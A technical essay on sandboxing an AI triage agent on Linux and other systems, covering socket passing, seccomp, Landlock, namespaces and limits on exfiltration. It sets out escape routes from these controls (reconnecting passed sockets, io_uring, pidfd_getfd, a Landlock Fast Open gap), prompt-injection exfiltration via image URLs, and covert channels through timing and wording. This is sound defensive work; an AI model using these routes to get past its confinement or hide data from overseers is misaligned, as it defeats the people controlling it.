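| Stream socket | `getsockopt` with SO_DOMAIN and SO_TYPE | An open file, or a datagram socket that can send to any address |
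| Connected | `getpeername` succeeds | A socket with no peer yet |
| Not listening | `getsockopt` with SO_ACCEPTCONN returns 0 | A socket that would let the sidecar accept callers |
| Expected peer | Compare the `getpeername` address with the expected one | The gateway's socket under the database's label |
| Close-on-exec set | Pass MSG_CMSG_CLOEXEC to `recvmsg` | Programs that the sidecar starts inheriting the connection |
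| Nothing left over | Close every descriptor that fails a check | Unused connections staying open for months |

An intruder in the sidecar can skip all these checks, so they protect only against mistakes by the broker. The broker therefore also checks the socket before sending it.

It is easy to forget to close unwanted descriptors. Cloudflare's sample receiver in Go returns an error if it gets more than one descriptor, without closing them. hyperhive's receiver takes ownership of every descriptor that arrives, so Rust closes them automatically if the function returns an error. The receiver also rejects a descriptor sent with a request that doesn't need one, but it does not check whether the descriptor is a socket or who the peer is.

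The manual says the kernel sets MSG_CTRUNC when the control buffer is too small. Koolstra (2026) points out in *net*, a proposed change to the Linux kernel, that the kernel also sets the flag when a security module refuses to let the receiver have a descriptor. The receiver can't tell the two cases apart or find out how many descriptors the sender attached, so Koolstra proposes a new socket option. Until something like it is available, the sidecar should treat the flag as a failed handover and ask again.

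The control channel runs in both directions, so a compromised sidecar could also send descriptors to the broker. Closing them on arrival is not a complete defence, because once the sender's call has succeeded, the last close of the file may happen on the receiver's side whatever the receiver does (Iwashima, 2025). If the file takes a long time to close, the broker could hang. Iwashima's patch for Linux therefore added SO_PASSRIGHTS, which a receiver can turn off to make the kernel refuse messages containing descriptors when the other side tries to send them. The option is on by default, so the broker has to turn it off on its end of the channel. FreeBSD's *unix* describes a similar option, which gives the sender a permission error.

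### What happens to TLS at the handover

If the broker authenticates the database with TLS and then passes the TCP socket to the sidecar, the sidecar can't use it. During the TLS handshake, the broker and the database agree on session keys. The broker's TLS library keeps these keys in the broker's memory, along with a count of the records sent and received. The socket carries only encrypted data, so without the keys, the sidecar can't read the database's replies, and the database will reject anything the sidecar writes.

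Passing the session keys along with the descriptor would require a TLS library that can export its state and load it in another process. When a colleague on the Varnish web cache suggested this, Boukelmoune replied in *TLS sandboxing* (2019) that he had not checked whether existing libraries could do this. The same exchange raised a doubt about QUIC, a newer protocol that runs over UDP. QUIC identifies a connection by an ID and lets it move between addresses, so passing a connected datagram socket may not be enough.

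Cloudflare avoided the problem by passing the socket before there were any keys. It wanted a new Go program to handle TLS 1.3 and its existing web server, nginx, to handle older versions, but both needed port 443. nginx accepted each connection and read the client's opening message. If the client offered TLS 1.3, nginx passed the socket to the Go program. The Go program then completed the handshake, or gave the socket back if it couldn't parse the message. Cloudflare's sample code sends only a two-character placeholder with the descriptor, so it doesn't show how the Go program got the bytes that nginx had already read.

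The broker can instead keep the TLS session and relay the data. It completes the handshake, creates a pair of local sockets and passes one to the sidecar. It decrypts what the database sends and writes it to the other socket, and encrypts the sidecar's replies before sending them to the database. The broker verifies the peer and holds all the keys. This is the strictest of the options because the sidecar holds a local socket that cannot be pointed at another address.

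The drawback is that the broker has to copy every byte, and its TLS library has to process data from the peer, for as long as the connection lasts. If the broker crashes, the connection drops. The expected-peer check also changes, because a local socket pair has no network address. SO_PEERCRED would show only that the broker created the pair, so the sidecar has to trust the label.

The broker can instead pass the plain TCP socket and let the sidecar do the TLS handshake. The broker is then out of the data path and cannot read the traffic. But it has checked only the peer's address, so the sidecar has to verify the certificate, and an intruder in the sidecar could skip that check. If the database requires a client certificate, the sidecar also needs the private key. An intruder could copy the key and use it from another machine, which isn't possible with a descriptor.

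Kernel TLS is a middle option. The broker does the handshake, verifies the peer, and then gives the session keys to the kernel, which encrypts and decrypts the data on that socket. The keys belong to the socket, so they should go with it when the broker passes the descriptor to the sidecar, which can then read and write unencrypted data. According to *Kernel TLS, NIC Offload, and Socket Sharding*, Linux added kernel TLS for sending in version 4.13, in 2017, and for receiving later. People usually use it for speed, and nobody seems to have published an account of using it to give an agent a connection.

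Before relying on kernel TLS, a builder would need to test that the kernel supports the cipher the two sides agree on, and that the broker's library has not read any of the peer's data beyond the handshake. The sidecar also needs code to handle TLS control messages that the peer can send later, such as a request to change keys, because a plain `read` returns an error when one arrives. The sidecar may be able to retrieve the session keys from the kernel, but these protect only one connection, whose contents it can already see.

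| Arrangement | Who verifies the peer | Who holds the session keys | Who holds a client certificate's private key | Who copies the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broker keeps TLS and passes a local socket | Broker | Broker | Broker | Broker |
| Sidecar does the handshake | Sidecar | Sidecar | Sidecar | Nobody |
| Kernel TLS | Broker | Kernel, after the broker's handshake | Broker | Nobody |

For the triage daemon, the relay is probably the best choice for all three connections. Tickets and model replies are mostly text, so copying them takes little processing, and an intruder can't tamper with the verification. Kernel TLS would make more sense for an agent that moves large files. The sidecar should do the handshake only if the company has a reason to keep the broker from reading the traffic.

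### Connected sockets in OpenSSH

OpenSSH, the standard program for logging in to remote machines, has accepted connected sockets from a helper for more than a decade. A user who can't reach a server directly can set a ProxyCommand, a program that makes the connection and normally keeps running to copy data in both directions. With the ProxyUseFdpass option, the program makes the connection, passes the socket's descriptor to `ssh` and exits. Miller (2013), in *CVS*, gave as reasons for the option that the helper no longer has to copy data and that `ssh` can call `getpeername` to get the server's address, as it would on a connection it had opened itself.

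fishface60 (2015), in *Inheriting capabilities*, explains that the helper's standard output is one end of a socket pair, and the helper sends the descriptor over it. According to a message in *Feature Request*, a discussion on the OpenSSH mailing list, `ssh` then assumes that an SSH server is at the other end and starts authenticating. This is the arrangement in which the receiver does the handshake. The keys never have to move, because the helper passes the socket before the encrypted session starts.

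systemd, which starts services on most Linux systems, still includes a helper that uses the option to reach local sockets and virtual machines, and installs the configuration for it by default. Few other programs work this way. fishface60 guessed that this was because passing descriptors is awkward in C and many languages' networking libraries don't support it. The triage daemon's database library may have the same limitation, so a builder should check early that it can use an existing socket.

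The OpenSSH option is meant for convenience and doesn't confine anything. The user names the server, and `ssh` passes the name to the helper but could still open connections of its own.

### hyperhive's snapshot transfer

hyperhive divides the work in almost the way the broker design requires. An agent's saved state can run to several gigabytes, and only a root process can read it out as a snapshot with `btrfs send`, a command of the btrfs file system. The developers did not want the root process to deal with the network. hyperhive's *hive-c0re* (2026) describes the core process as an unprivileged daemon that manages the agents' containers. A separate helper called hive-priv runs as root.

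An operator starts a transfer by naming an agent, a snapshot and a peer machine. In hyperhive's *feat(#2862): push a snapshot to a peer hive's store over the mesh*, the core process looks up the peer in the operator's configuration, which must give its WireGuard address and port. The receiving service normally uses port 51821, but the sender can't confirm this because it cannot read the other machine's settings. If the port is missing, the core process therefore reports which option to set and makes no connection.

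The core process then connects, writes the header with the agent's name, and sends hive-priv a request with the connected socket attached. It closes its own copy of the socket as soon as `sendmsg` succeeds, before waiting for a reply. If it kept the copy open, the receiver would wait for an end of stream that never came, and the sender would report success for a snapshot the receiver had not saved.

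hive-priv checks that one descriptor arrived and that the names in the request are valid. It starts `btrfs send` with the socket as its standard output, and the snapshot goes straight to the peer. The core process can restart during the transfer without interrupting it. The request that hive-priv receives contains no network address, and its code for this operation has no step that connects to anything.

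The transfer uses no TLS. WireGuard encrypts the packets below TCP, so the core process has no session keys to lose at the handover. WireGuard also ties each peer's address to a private key, and hyperhive treats this as sufficient authentication. This would also suit the triage daemon if the company already ran a WireGuard network, but WireGuard identifies only the machine, so any process on the database machine that could take over the database's port would pass the check.

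However, hive-priv is a privileged program, not a model-driven one, and the agents do not get their connections through this mechanism. hyperhive's *hive-priv-sock* (2026) explains that its developers limited hive-priv to a small set of requests to make the boundary easier to audit. The language models run in the containers, and hyperhive's *docs/security.md* treats the container as the boundary around each agent.

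The transfer therefore shows that a process can do useful work on a connection whose address it never receives, but not that the arrangement can contain a hostile process. hive-priv runs as root and could open a connection at any time if its code included the call, but an auditor can read the code and confirm that it doesn't. Reading the triage sidecar's code can't give the same assurance, so the kernel has to refuse the sidecar's calls to open connections.

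## Removing the sidecar's own power to reach the network

Giving the sidecar a connected socket does not remove any of its ordinary powers, so the builder has to remove them separately. The sidecar can also repurpose some of the sockets it receives, so the controls have to cover both the sockets the broker supplies and any the sidecar might create.

### What Linux allows on a passed socket

If a program calls `connect` with a new address on a connected TCP socket, the kernel returns the error EISCONN. This gives little protection because the program can first dissolve the connection by calling `connect` with the address family AF_UNSPEC. Linux has allowed this since version 2.2, according to *connect(2)*.

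A program can also turn a dissolved socket into a listening one without calling `bind` first. Linux picks a local port itself when a program calls `listen` on an unbound socket. The developers of Wasmtime, a program that runs WebAssembly code, confirmed this by experiment and note it in *tcp.rs*. If a builder blocked `socket` and `bind` but forgot `connect` and `listen`, an intruder could therefore turn the ticket database's socket into a backdoor.

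A network namespace, which is a kernel partition with its own interfaces, addresses and routes, does not by itself stop an intruder in the sidecar from reconnecting a socket to another server. A socket stays in the namespace where the broker created it, even after the broker passes it to a process in another namespace, so the sidecar can run in a namespace with no routes and still read from the database at 10.20.0.8. But if an intruder disconnects that socket and tries to reconnect it to the payroll server at 10.30.0.4, the kernel looks up the route in the broker's namespace and may well find one. The sidecar therefore also needs a control that stops it from calling `connect`.

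Datagram sockets are worse because calling `connect` on a UDP socket sets only a default destination, and the program can still put a different address on any message. A passed UDP socket would let the sidecar send to every machine the broker's namespace can reach. The broker should therefore never pass one, and the sidecar should be unable to create one.

If the broker keeps the TLS sessions and relays the data, as suggested for the triage daemon, the sidecar holds only local stream sockets, which it cannot reconnect. The controls on passed TCP sockets then protect against a mistake in the broker or a later change to the design. Whether the broker relays data or passes TCP sockets, the sidecar must not be able to create new sockets.

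### An empty network namespace

The simplest control is to start the sidecar in a new network namespace and add nothing to it. A new namespace contains only a loopback interface, which is off, so there is no route to any other machine. Attempts to connect over IP fail because the network is unreachable, whichever protocol or system call the process uses. The namespace therefore still works when a list of forbidden calls misses one.

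A new network namespace leaves two gaps. The first is the passed socket, which belongs to the broker's namespace. The second is any Unix domain socket with a path in the file system, because a process that can see the socket file and write to it can connect from any network namespace. On many servers, one of those files belongs to a container manager such as Docker, which could start an unconfined program with full network access if the sidecar requested it. A new namespace does hide outside sockets with abstract names, which exist only in the kernel, because each network namespace has its own set of those names.

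Creating a network namespace requires the CAP_SYS_ADMIN privilege, which a broker should not hold for months just to start one child process. A small launcher can hold it instead, create the namespace, give up the privilege and then start the sidecar.

### A seccomp filter

A seccomp filter is a short program that the kernel runs at each system call. It receives the call's number, the processor architecture and up to six arguments. It can allow the call, make it fail with an error, end the process or refer the decision to another process. Child processes inherit the filter, and no process can remove it.

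The filter can't read the process's memory, and a `connect` call gives it only a pointer to the address. It therefore can't distinguish the ticket database from an attacker's server, so no filter can enforce a list of permitted hosts by itself. A practical advantage of the broker design is that the sidecar doesn't need such a list. Every call to `connect` should fail, and the filter can enforce that rule.

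On 64-bit Linux, a program that calls `send` normally makes the system call `sendto` with a destination pointer of zero. The filter can check for that zero without reading memory. With `sendmsg`, the destination is inside a structure in memory that the filter cannot read, so the filter has to allow or refuse the call without checking the destination. If a client library needs `sendmsg`, the builder can allow it, provided that the sidecar holds no datagram sockets and cannot create any.

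The following is a worked example for the triage sidecar, not a complete filter.

```
if architecture != x86_64:             end the process
if call == sendto:                     allow only if destination pointer == 0
if call == clone:                      allow only without new-namespace flags
if call == clone3:                     fail as if the call did not exist
if call in calls_the_sidecar_needs:    allow
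otherwise:                             fail with a permission error
```

The list `calls_the_sidecar_needs` includes `read`, `write`, `recvfrom` and `recvmsg`, but leaves out `socket`, `bind`, `listen`, `accept`, `accept4` and `connect`. It can include `socketpair`, which many language runtimes use for internal signals, because `socketpair` only creates two local sockets connected to each other.

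Listing the permitted system calls is safer than listing the forbidden ones, because the filter then blocks any that its author overlooked. Linux has several hundred system calls and gains more in most years, and the same operation can have more than one entry point, like the `socketcall` that Langley's patch had to handle. The disadvantage is that a library update may start using a harmless call that the list omits, and the daemon then fails for no obvious reason.

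`clone3` is an example of the memory problem. Like `clone`, it starts new processes and threads and can create namespaces. The filter can check `clone`'s flags because they are passed as a plain argument, but it can't check `clone3`'s because they are in a structure in memory. If the filter returns the error for a system call that doesn't exist, the standard C library falls back from `clone3` to `clone`.

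The builder also has to choose whether a blocked attempt to connect returns an error or ends the process. An error is usually better for a daemon that should run for months, because a library can then fail to send a crash report without stopping incident triage. But the builder should log these errors, since a sidecar that suddenly tries to connect may be compromised.

### landstrip and the deciding process

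landstrip, a sandbox for coding agents, gets around the filter's inability to read addresses by having a second process decide. Its version 0.9.0 starts the agent's program in a child process and keeps a parent process outside the sandbox. When the program calls `connect` or `bind`, the filter suspends the call and the kernel notifies the parent.

For a `connect` call, the parent then does the following:

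1. It copies the address out of the program's memory.
2. It obtains a duplicate of the program's socket with the system call `pidfd_getfd`.
3. It checks the socket's type and the address. For TCP, the address must be on the machine's own loopback interface, and the port must be on a list of proxy ports.
4. It makes the connection itself, using the duplicate and its own copy of the address.
5. It returns the result to the program, which now has a connected socket.

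In the fourth step, the parent uses its own copy of the address, so it connects to exactly the address it checked. If it only approved the call and let the kernel continue, the kernel would read the address from the program's memory again, and another thread could have replaced it in the meantime. The broker never looks up a host name twice for the same reason.

landstrip solves a harder problem than the triage daemon has. Its programs choose a destination and the parent checks it, so they can use ordinary client libraries and an egress proxy. The sidecar gets its connections from the broker and can do with plain refusal, which needs no extra process and no code that parses addresses from a hostile program. However, a deciding process would help with a database library that insists on opening its own connection. The broker could intercept the library's `connect` call, ignore the address,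 and substitute a connection to the ticket database. The kernel lets a deciding process place a descriptor in the suspended program's table, so this should work, though the builder would have to write and maintain it.

The source code also shows how easily a list of forbidden calls can miss something. By default, landstrip blocks UDP, raw packets and Unix domain sockets, but it allows socket families it does not recognise, such as vsock, which connects virtual machines to their hosts. The filter also has no rule for `listen`. Linux chooses a port automatically if a program calls `listen` without first calling `bind`, so a program might be able to accept connections that way unless another layer stops it.

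Just before it starts the program, landstrip closes the descriptors that the program would otherwise inherit. This is good practice, but it would probably also close the triage sidecar's control channel, so anyone reusing landstrip would have to make an exception for that channel.

### Landlock's network rules

Landlock is a Linux security module that lets a process give up some of its own rights without an administrator's help. The process first names the kinds of action the kernel should refuse, then adds rules for exceptions (Salaün, 2026, *Landlock*). Two kinds apply to TCP, binding and connecting. Two apply to UDP, one for binding and one for both connecting and sending to an explicit destination. For the sidecar, the launcher names all four and adds no exceptions. The restrictions apply to every child process, and nobody can lift them afterwards.

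A Landlock exception specifies a port but not a host. A rule that allows port 5432, which PostgreSQL databases normally use, lets the sidecar connect to that port on every machine it can reach. This limitation makes Landlock a weak allowlist, but it doesn't matter when there are no exceptions.

Landlock works well with passed sockets. In an early draft of its UDP controls, Buffet, in *[PATCH v2 1/6] landlock*, described the security boundary as preventing a process from acquiring a bound or connected socket. The draft left ordinary sending and receiving unchecked to keep them fast. A sidecar can therefore use a connection it receives from the broker, even though it could not have opened that connection itself. Because the kernel checks the process that makes the call, Landlock also stops the sidecar from connecting a passed TCP socket to another address, while an empty network namespace does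 not.

But Landlock does not stop everything an intruder could do with that socket. Buffet (2026), in *landlock*, notes that the code specifically allows `connect` with AF_UNSPEC, so the sidecar can still dissolve the connection. Salaün lists no right that covers `listen`. Since a port is chosen automatically, Landlock alone probably lets the sidecar turn a passed TCP socket into a listening one in the broker's namespace, so the seccomp filter has to prevent this.

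The TCP rights also don't cover related protocols such as SCTP and MPTCP. MPTCP spreads one connection over several network paths and falls back to ordinary TCP if the other side doesn't support it. A process that can create an MPTCP socket can therefore reach an ordinary web server despite the TCP restrictions. Older kernels applied the restrictions to these protocols too, but the developers treated that as a bug and fixed it.

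Landlock's TCP rules also contained a mistake. TCP Fast Open lets a program open a connection with a send call. In July 2026, Buffet, in *[PATCH v2 1/2] landlock* (2026), reported that the check on `connect` had not covered this route since Landlock first gained TCP rules. According to the Linux kernel's *kernel/linux.git/security/landlock, branch v7.2-rc5* (2026), the maintainers accepted the fix that month and marked it for older kernels too. Stopping the sidecar from creating sockets would not have been enough, because an intruder could have disconnected a passed TCP socket and then used Fast Open to connect it to a new address. A seccomp filter that refused both `socket` and `connect` would have left the intruder no unconnected TCP socket to use, which is a good argument for having more than one control.

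Landlock's features depend on the kernel, and programs can ask for the version of its interface. The ones that matter here arrived as follows.

| Landlock version | Linux version | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.7 | TCP binding and connecting |
| 6 | 6.12 | Connections to abstract local sockets outside the sandbox |
| 8 | 7.0 | Applying the restrictions to all threads of a process at once |
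| 9 | 7.1, judging by the versions on either side | Connections to local sockets that have a path |
| 10 | 7.2 | UDP binding, connecting and explicit destinations |
| 12 | Later than 7.2 | Use of root privileges and namespaces |

Before version 8, a process with several threads could restrict only the calling thread and its later children. Many language runtimes start threads before the program's own code runs, so the launcher should apply the restrictions while it still has a single thread.

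The launcher should require a minimum version and refuse to start the sidecar below it, because the sidecar's builder controls the machine and needs to know that the restrictions are in place. Salaün recommends instead that applications use whatever features the kernel supports and carry on without the rest, which is sensible for a program distributed to users with many different kernels.

### systemd's network settings

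Many daemons run under systemd, which can apply most of these controls from a configuration file. The file below is an example for the triage sidecar.

```
[Service]
User=triage-sidecar
NoNewPrivileges=yes
PrivateNetwork=yes
RestrictAddressFamilies=none
IPAddressDeny=any
RestrictNamespaces=yes
SystemCallArchitectures=native
SystemCallFilter=@system-service
SystemCallFilter=~socket bind listen accept accept4 connect
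SystemCallFilter=~io_uring_setup io_uring_enter io_uring_register
SystemCallFilter=~pidfd_getfd ptrace process_vm_readv process_vm_writev
SystemCallErrorNumber=EPERM
```

`PrivateNetwork` creates an empty network namespace. `RestrictAddressFamilies` filters the `socket` call, and setting it to `none` blocks every socket family. `IPAddressDeny` drops IP packets to and from the service's sockets. The first `SystemCallFilter` line permits a broad group of calls that ordinary services use, and the lines with a tilde remove some of them.

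None of the three network settings stops the sidecar from reconnecting a passed TCP socket. The socket belongs to the broker's namespace, `RestrictAddressFamilies` affects only the creation of sockets, and `IPAddressDeny` applies to sockets that the service's own processes create. The broker can therefore pass a working connection to the sidecar despite these restrictions, but of the settings here, only the system call filter prevents the sidecar from reconnecting the socket.

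As a second barrier, the builder can limit the broker's service to a list of permitted addresses. The kernel ties a socket to the service that created it, so the list should still apply after the broker hands the socket over. If the list permits only the gateway, the database and the operators' machines, an intruder who managed to reconnect a passed socket could reach nothing else.

The settings apply to every process in a service, so if the broker starts the sidecar as its own child, `PrivateNetwork` cuts off the broker as well. The sidecar therefore needs its own service. The broker can start one with `systemd-run --pipe`, which passes on the caller's standard input, and use that input as the control channel. `SystemCallFilter` selects calls by name and can't check their arguments, so it can't restrict `sendto` to calls whose destination pointer is zero. A builder who wants this rule has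 to install a separate filter.

### Local services, io_uring and other processes' descriptors

A process with no route to the network may still reach it through another process on the same machine. The filter blocks this by refusing `socket` and `connect`, but a second safeguard is worth having because access to a container manager's socket gives nearly full control of the machine. The builder can hide the socket files from the sidecar's view of the file system. Landlock's versions 6 and 9 can also refuse connections to local sockets created by a process outside the sandbox. These restrictions do not affect the control channel, which is already connected when they begin.

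io_uring is a way of asking the kernel to do work without making a system call for each request. The program writes requests into memory that it shares with the kernel, and one call can start many of them. The requests can create sockets and connect them. A seccomp filter checks only the calls that set up and run the queue, so it can refuse `connect` and still let a connection through by this route. The simplest remedy is to refuse `io_uring_setup` and make sure that the sidecar inherits no existing queue. Most network libraries can work without io_uring, at some cost in speed. The empty namespace still applies to sockets made in this way, and so should Landlock, whose checks run when the kernel carries out the operation.

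A hostile sidecar could also take a descriptor from another process with `pidfd_getfd`, the call landstrip uses to duplicate its program's socket. Linux allows this call when the caller has permission to trace the target, as a debugger does, and on many systems a process can trace others that run as the same user. An intruder in the sidecar could then copy the broker's listening socket or read the TLS session keys from the broker's memory. Running the sidecar and the broker as different users prevents this. The filter should also refuse `ptrace` and `pidfd_getfd`. Landlock adds a third barrier, because a process it restricts can trace only processes whose restrictions include its own.

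Finally, the sidecar should not be able to create namespaces. An ordinary process can usually create a user namespace, which gives it every root privilege, but only over things inside that namespace. These privileges would not give the sidecar a route to the network, but they would let it exercise parts of the kernel normally reserved for administrators. *[PATCH v2 0/9] Landlock* (Salaün, 2026), which proposes Landlock's newest controls, lists several vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit only through privileges gained this way, including "Dirty Frag" and "Fragnesia" from 2026. All the controls described here depend on the kernel, so a successful attack on it would remove them all.

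### Systems that restrict the socket itself

On Linux, a connected socket does not limit what its holder may do with it, so the builder has to restrict the process instead. FreeBSD's Capsicum can restrict the process through its capability mode, and it also lets the broker reduce the rights on a descriptor before passing it. The broker could keep the rights to read, write and shut down the connection, and drop the rights to connect, bind, listen and accept. Dropping the right to connect also prevents the holder from sending a datagram to an explicit address. The reduced rights stay with the descriptor when it moves to another process, and nobody can add back the dropped ones. The recipient could therefore use the socket only for its existing connection.

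OpenBSD's `pledge` also restricts the process, but a `pledge` call is much shorter than a seccomp filter. A program names the groups of operations it will use from then on, and the kernel kills it if it tries anything else. The group `inet` covers internet sockets, including `connect` and `listen`. A sidecar could pledge only `stdio`, which allows reading and writing on existing descriptors, and `recvfd`, which allows receiving new ones. Together, these match the sidecar's policy almost exactly. Sending to an explicit address requires a further group, so the process could not freely choose destinations through a UDP socket either.

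WebAssembly is another approach. Code compiled to WebAssembly can't make system calls and can use only the functions that its host program provides. WASI is a standard set of such functions, and Wasmtime implements its sockets. A TCP socket in Wasmtime can go from new to connecting to connected, or from new to listening, but once connected it never becomes new again. A second connection attempt returns an error, so the AF_UNSPEC problem doesn't arise. The host can check every address before the WebAssembly code binds, connects or listens, and it resets incoming connections from callers that the policy doesn't allow. It can also forbid TCP sockets altogether.

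For the triage daemon, the host would block new sockets and provide each of the broker's connections as an input stream and an output stream. The main obstacle is that the whole agent, including its model client and database library, would have to run as WebAssembly.

capOS starts from the other end, with processes that have no authority until another program grants it. According to capOS's *Capability Model*, there is no system call for opening a resource by path, and a new process finds its initial capabilities listed in a read-only page of memory.

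capOS also has no equivalent of Capsicum's separate rights, on the principle that "the interface IS the permission". A process that holds a capability can call every method in its interface. If it should be able to do less, a trusted program gives it a different capability with fewer methods, which passes the permitted calls on to the original. For example, a process that should contact only one website would receive an `HttpEndpoint` for that site instead of the general `Fetch`.

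By that principle, capOS's draft network interface grants too much authority. Its `TcpSocket` has the methods `connect`, `send`, `recv` and `close`. The `connect` method takes an address and a port, so the right to use a socket includes the right to choose its destination. The draft does not specify what `connect` does on a socket that is already connected. An implementation might refuse, as Wasmtime does, or might allow a new connection, as Linux does after a `connect` call with `AF_UNSPEC`. A broker on capOS should not leave this to the implementation. It could connect the `TcpSocket`, keep it, and grant the sidecar a narrower interface such as this one.

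```
interface ConnectedStream {
    write  @0 (bytes :Data) -> (count :UInt32);
    read   @1 (limit :UInt32) -> (bytes :Data);
    finish @2 () -> ();
}
```

This example interface is not part of capOS. Its holder has no method that accepts an address, so an auditor can confirm by reading three lines that the holder cannot choose a peer. The relay on Linux has a similar effect, but a Linux process has hundreds of other system calls, which the builder has to deal with separately.

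### A policy for the triage sidecar

The launcher has to apply the Linux controls in the right order. It first creates the network namespace, while it still has the privilege to do so, and then switches to the sidecar's own user. It closes every descriptor except the control channel, applies Landlock, and applies the seccomp filter last because the filter may refuse the calls that Landlock needs. Then it starts the sidecar. If any step fails, the launcher exits and the incident gets no automatic triage, which is better than running an unconfined agent.

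When the broker relays all three connections, as the table assumes, the filter and the separate user provide most of the protection. The empty namespace is easy enough to add in every case. Landlock is mainly a backup, so a company on an older kernel can reasonably start without it.

| What an intruder in the sidecar might try | Main control | Backup |
|---|---|---|
| Create a network socket of any kind | Filter refuses `socket` | Empty namespace has no routes |
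| Connect to a host of its choice | Filter refuses `connect` | Empty namespace, and Landlock for TCP and UDP |
| Point a passed connection elsewhere | Broker passes only local stream sockets | Filter refuses `connect`, and an address list covers the broker's sockets |
| Listen for callers | Filter refuses `bind`, `listen` and `accept` | Empty namespace |
| Send a datagram to an address of its choice | Broker passes no datagram sockets, and filter refuses `socket` | Filter allows `sendto` only with no destination |
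| Ask another service on the machine for help | Filter refuses `socket` and `connect` | File system without socket files, and Landlock from version 9 |
| Connect through io_uring | Filter refuses `io_uring_setup` | Empty namespace and Landlock |
| Copy the broker's descriptors or keys | Separate user accounts | Filter refuses `pidfd_getfd` and `ptrace`, and Landlock limits tracing |
| Use a descriptor left open by mistake | Launcher closes all but the control channel | Broker sets close-on-exec on its descriptors |
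| Create a namespace to attack the kernel | Filter refuses `unshare`, `setns` and the namespace flags of `clone` | Landlock from version 12 |
| Send harmful requests to the gateway or the database | None of these controls | None of these controls |

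## Limiting what the agent can ask of a connected peer

The controls on the sidecar stop it from opening connections, but they don't check what it sends over existing ones. Many protocols let a client name another machine in a request, and the program at the other end then connects to that machine. An intruder who can't call `connect` may therefore be able to reach another machine by sending an SQL statement to the ticket database.

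### Requests that name another destination

A TCP connection leads to one address and port, but one address can serve thousands of websites. In HTTP, the client names the site it wants in each request. If the broker connects the sidecar to a server at a large hosting company, an intruder may be able to ask that server for a different site, including one the intruder rents there. TLS doesn't reliably prevent this. The broker can fix the site's name during the handshake, but some servers use the name in the later request instead. To limit the sidecar to one site, a relay has to read every request and check the name.

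A web proxy's purpose is to connect to other machines. If the sidecar sends `CONNECT payroll.internal:443`, the proxy opens a connection to the payroll server and copies bytes both ways. SSH has a similar feature called forwarding, in which the client names a host and port and the SSH server connects to it. Reverse forwarding makes the server listen on a port and forward incoming connections to the client, so one SSH connection can restore the ability to both connect and listen. A mail server looks up each recipient's domain and connects to that domain's mail server, so whoever writes the recipient's address chooses the destination.

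Databases can do this too. PostgreSQL's optional `dblink` extension has functions that connect to another database at an address given in the query. A sufficiently privileged user can also use `COPY ... TO PROGRAM` to make PostgreSQL run a shell command and feed it the results of a query. Many model providers will also download an image from a URL in the request, or let the model search the web from the provider's own machines.

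The connection can even come from a machine that the sidecar never talks to. If the ticket system displays assessments as formatted text, an injected instruction could get the model to include an image whose URL points to the attacker's server and contains a customer's phone number. When somebody opens the ticket, their browser requests the image and sends the number to the attacker.

### The confused deputy and the restriction for each peer

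In each of these cases the peer acts as a confused deputy. Suppose the payroll server accepts connections from the database server because an administrator trusts that machine. An intruder in the sidecar sends SQL that calls `dblink` with the payroll server's address. The database checks that the sidecar's account may call the function, and the payroll server checks that the connection comes from a trusted machine. Both checks succeed, but neither program checks whether the sidecar may reach the payroll server.

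Norm Hardy named this problem in 1988, and *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes capabilities as an answer to it. In a capability system, the sidecar would have to send its own right to reach the payroll server with the request, and it has no such right. SQL, SSH and HTTP requests carry only a name, and the peer uses its own authority to act on it. The builder therefore has to turn off the feature or limit the names the peer will accept.

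| Peer | How a client can reach further | Restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Web server with many sites | Names another site in the request | A relay checks the site's name in every request |
| Web proxy | Names a host in a `CONNECT` request | The proxy accepts only listed hosts and ports from this client |
| SSH server | Asks for forwarding, or runs a network program in a shell | The server refuses forwarding and runs one fixed command for this key |
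| Mail server | Names a recipient at any domain | The server accepts only listed recipients from this account |
| Database | Calls a function that connects elsewhere or runs a program | The account can't use those functions, and a firewall blocks new connections from the database machine |
| Model gateway | Supplies a URL to download, or turns on web search | The gateway refuses both |

The peer or a trusted relay has to enforce these restrictions, and some of them must be combined with others. Refusing SSH forwarding achieves little if the agent still gets a shell, since it can run its own forwarding program on the peer. On a database, the firewall covers functions that the administrator forgot to restrict or that a later extension adds.

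### Data that leaves over a permitted connection

Even if a peer contacts nobody else, data sent to it by the sidecar can leak if the attacker can read it there, as a customer may be able to read a ticket. Data can also leak, less obviously, through a legitimate model provider. If the sidecar can choose the API key (the secret that identifies the paying account), an injected instruction could supply the attacker's key, and files uploaded with it would go to the attacker's account.

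A rate limit puts an upper bound on the loss. If the broker's relay lets the sidecar send 4,000 bytes a second, the most that can leave in a day is:

4,000 bytes × 86,400 seconds = 345,600,000 bytes, or about 346 MB

A limit of 4,000 bytes per second lets out 172,800 tickets a day if the average ticket has 2,000 bytes of text, so a limit that sounds strict can still let out a whole database over a weekend.

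A volume limit suits this daemon better than a rate limit because its work comes in bursts. Suppose it handles 200 alarms a day and sends the model about 30,000 bytes for each, or 6 MB in all. The relay could allow 50,000 bytes per alarm, which caps a normal day at 10 MB. A rate limit with the same daily cap would allow about 116 bytes a second, so each 30,000-byte request would take more than four minutes. A per-alarm limit also means that an intruder can send almost nothing when there are few alarms. The relay still needs a daily maximum, because an attacker may be able to set off alarms.

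Neither kind of limit protects a small secret. A 400-byte private key fits in one request, and at 4,000 bytes a second it takes a tenth of a second to send. The sidecar should therefore not have such secrets.

Restricting the form of the output can reduce the leak much further. In *AgenticOS*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose an operating system for agents and list the ways an agent could still send hidden messages through permitted operations. It could encode them in the time between calls, the length of its output, whether it makes a call, or its choice among acceptable wordings. Their system would send requests in fixed time windows, pad output to a fixed size, and require templates for sensitive work. They accept that these measures slow the hidden channels without closing them.

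Suppose the triage daemon could only choose one of 16 standard assessments. Each choice would carry four bits, so 200 assessments a day would carry 800 bits, or 100 bytes, ignoring timing. That is tiny compared with 10 MB, but a 256-bit encryption key would still leak in 64 assessments, about a third of a day's work. The operator would also lose the written explanation that makes the assessments useful.

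### Whether an agent should have a byte stream

Zhao and colleagues would not give an agent a connected socket. They permanently forbid `read` and `write` as well as `socket` and `connect`, and their build tool must reject any component that brings in a raw socket. They argue that such calls are harmless individually but can express almost anything when combined. A process that can write arbitrary bytes can use any protocol the peer supports, and can hide one protocol inside another.

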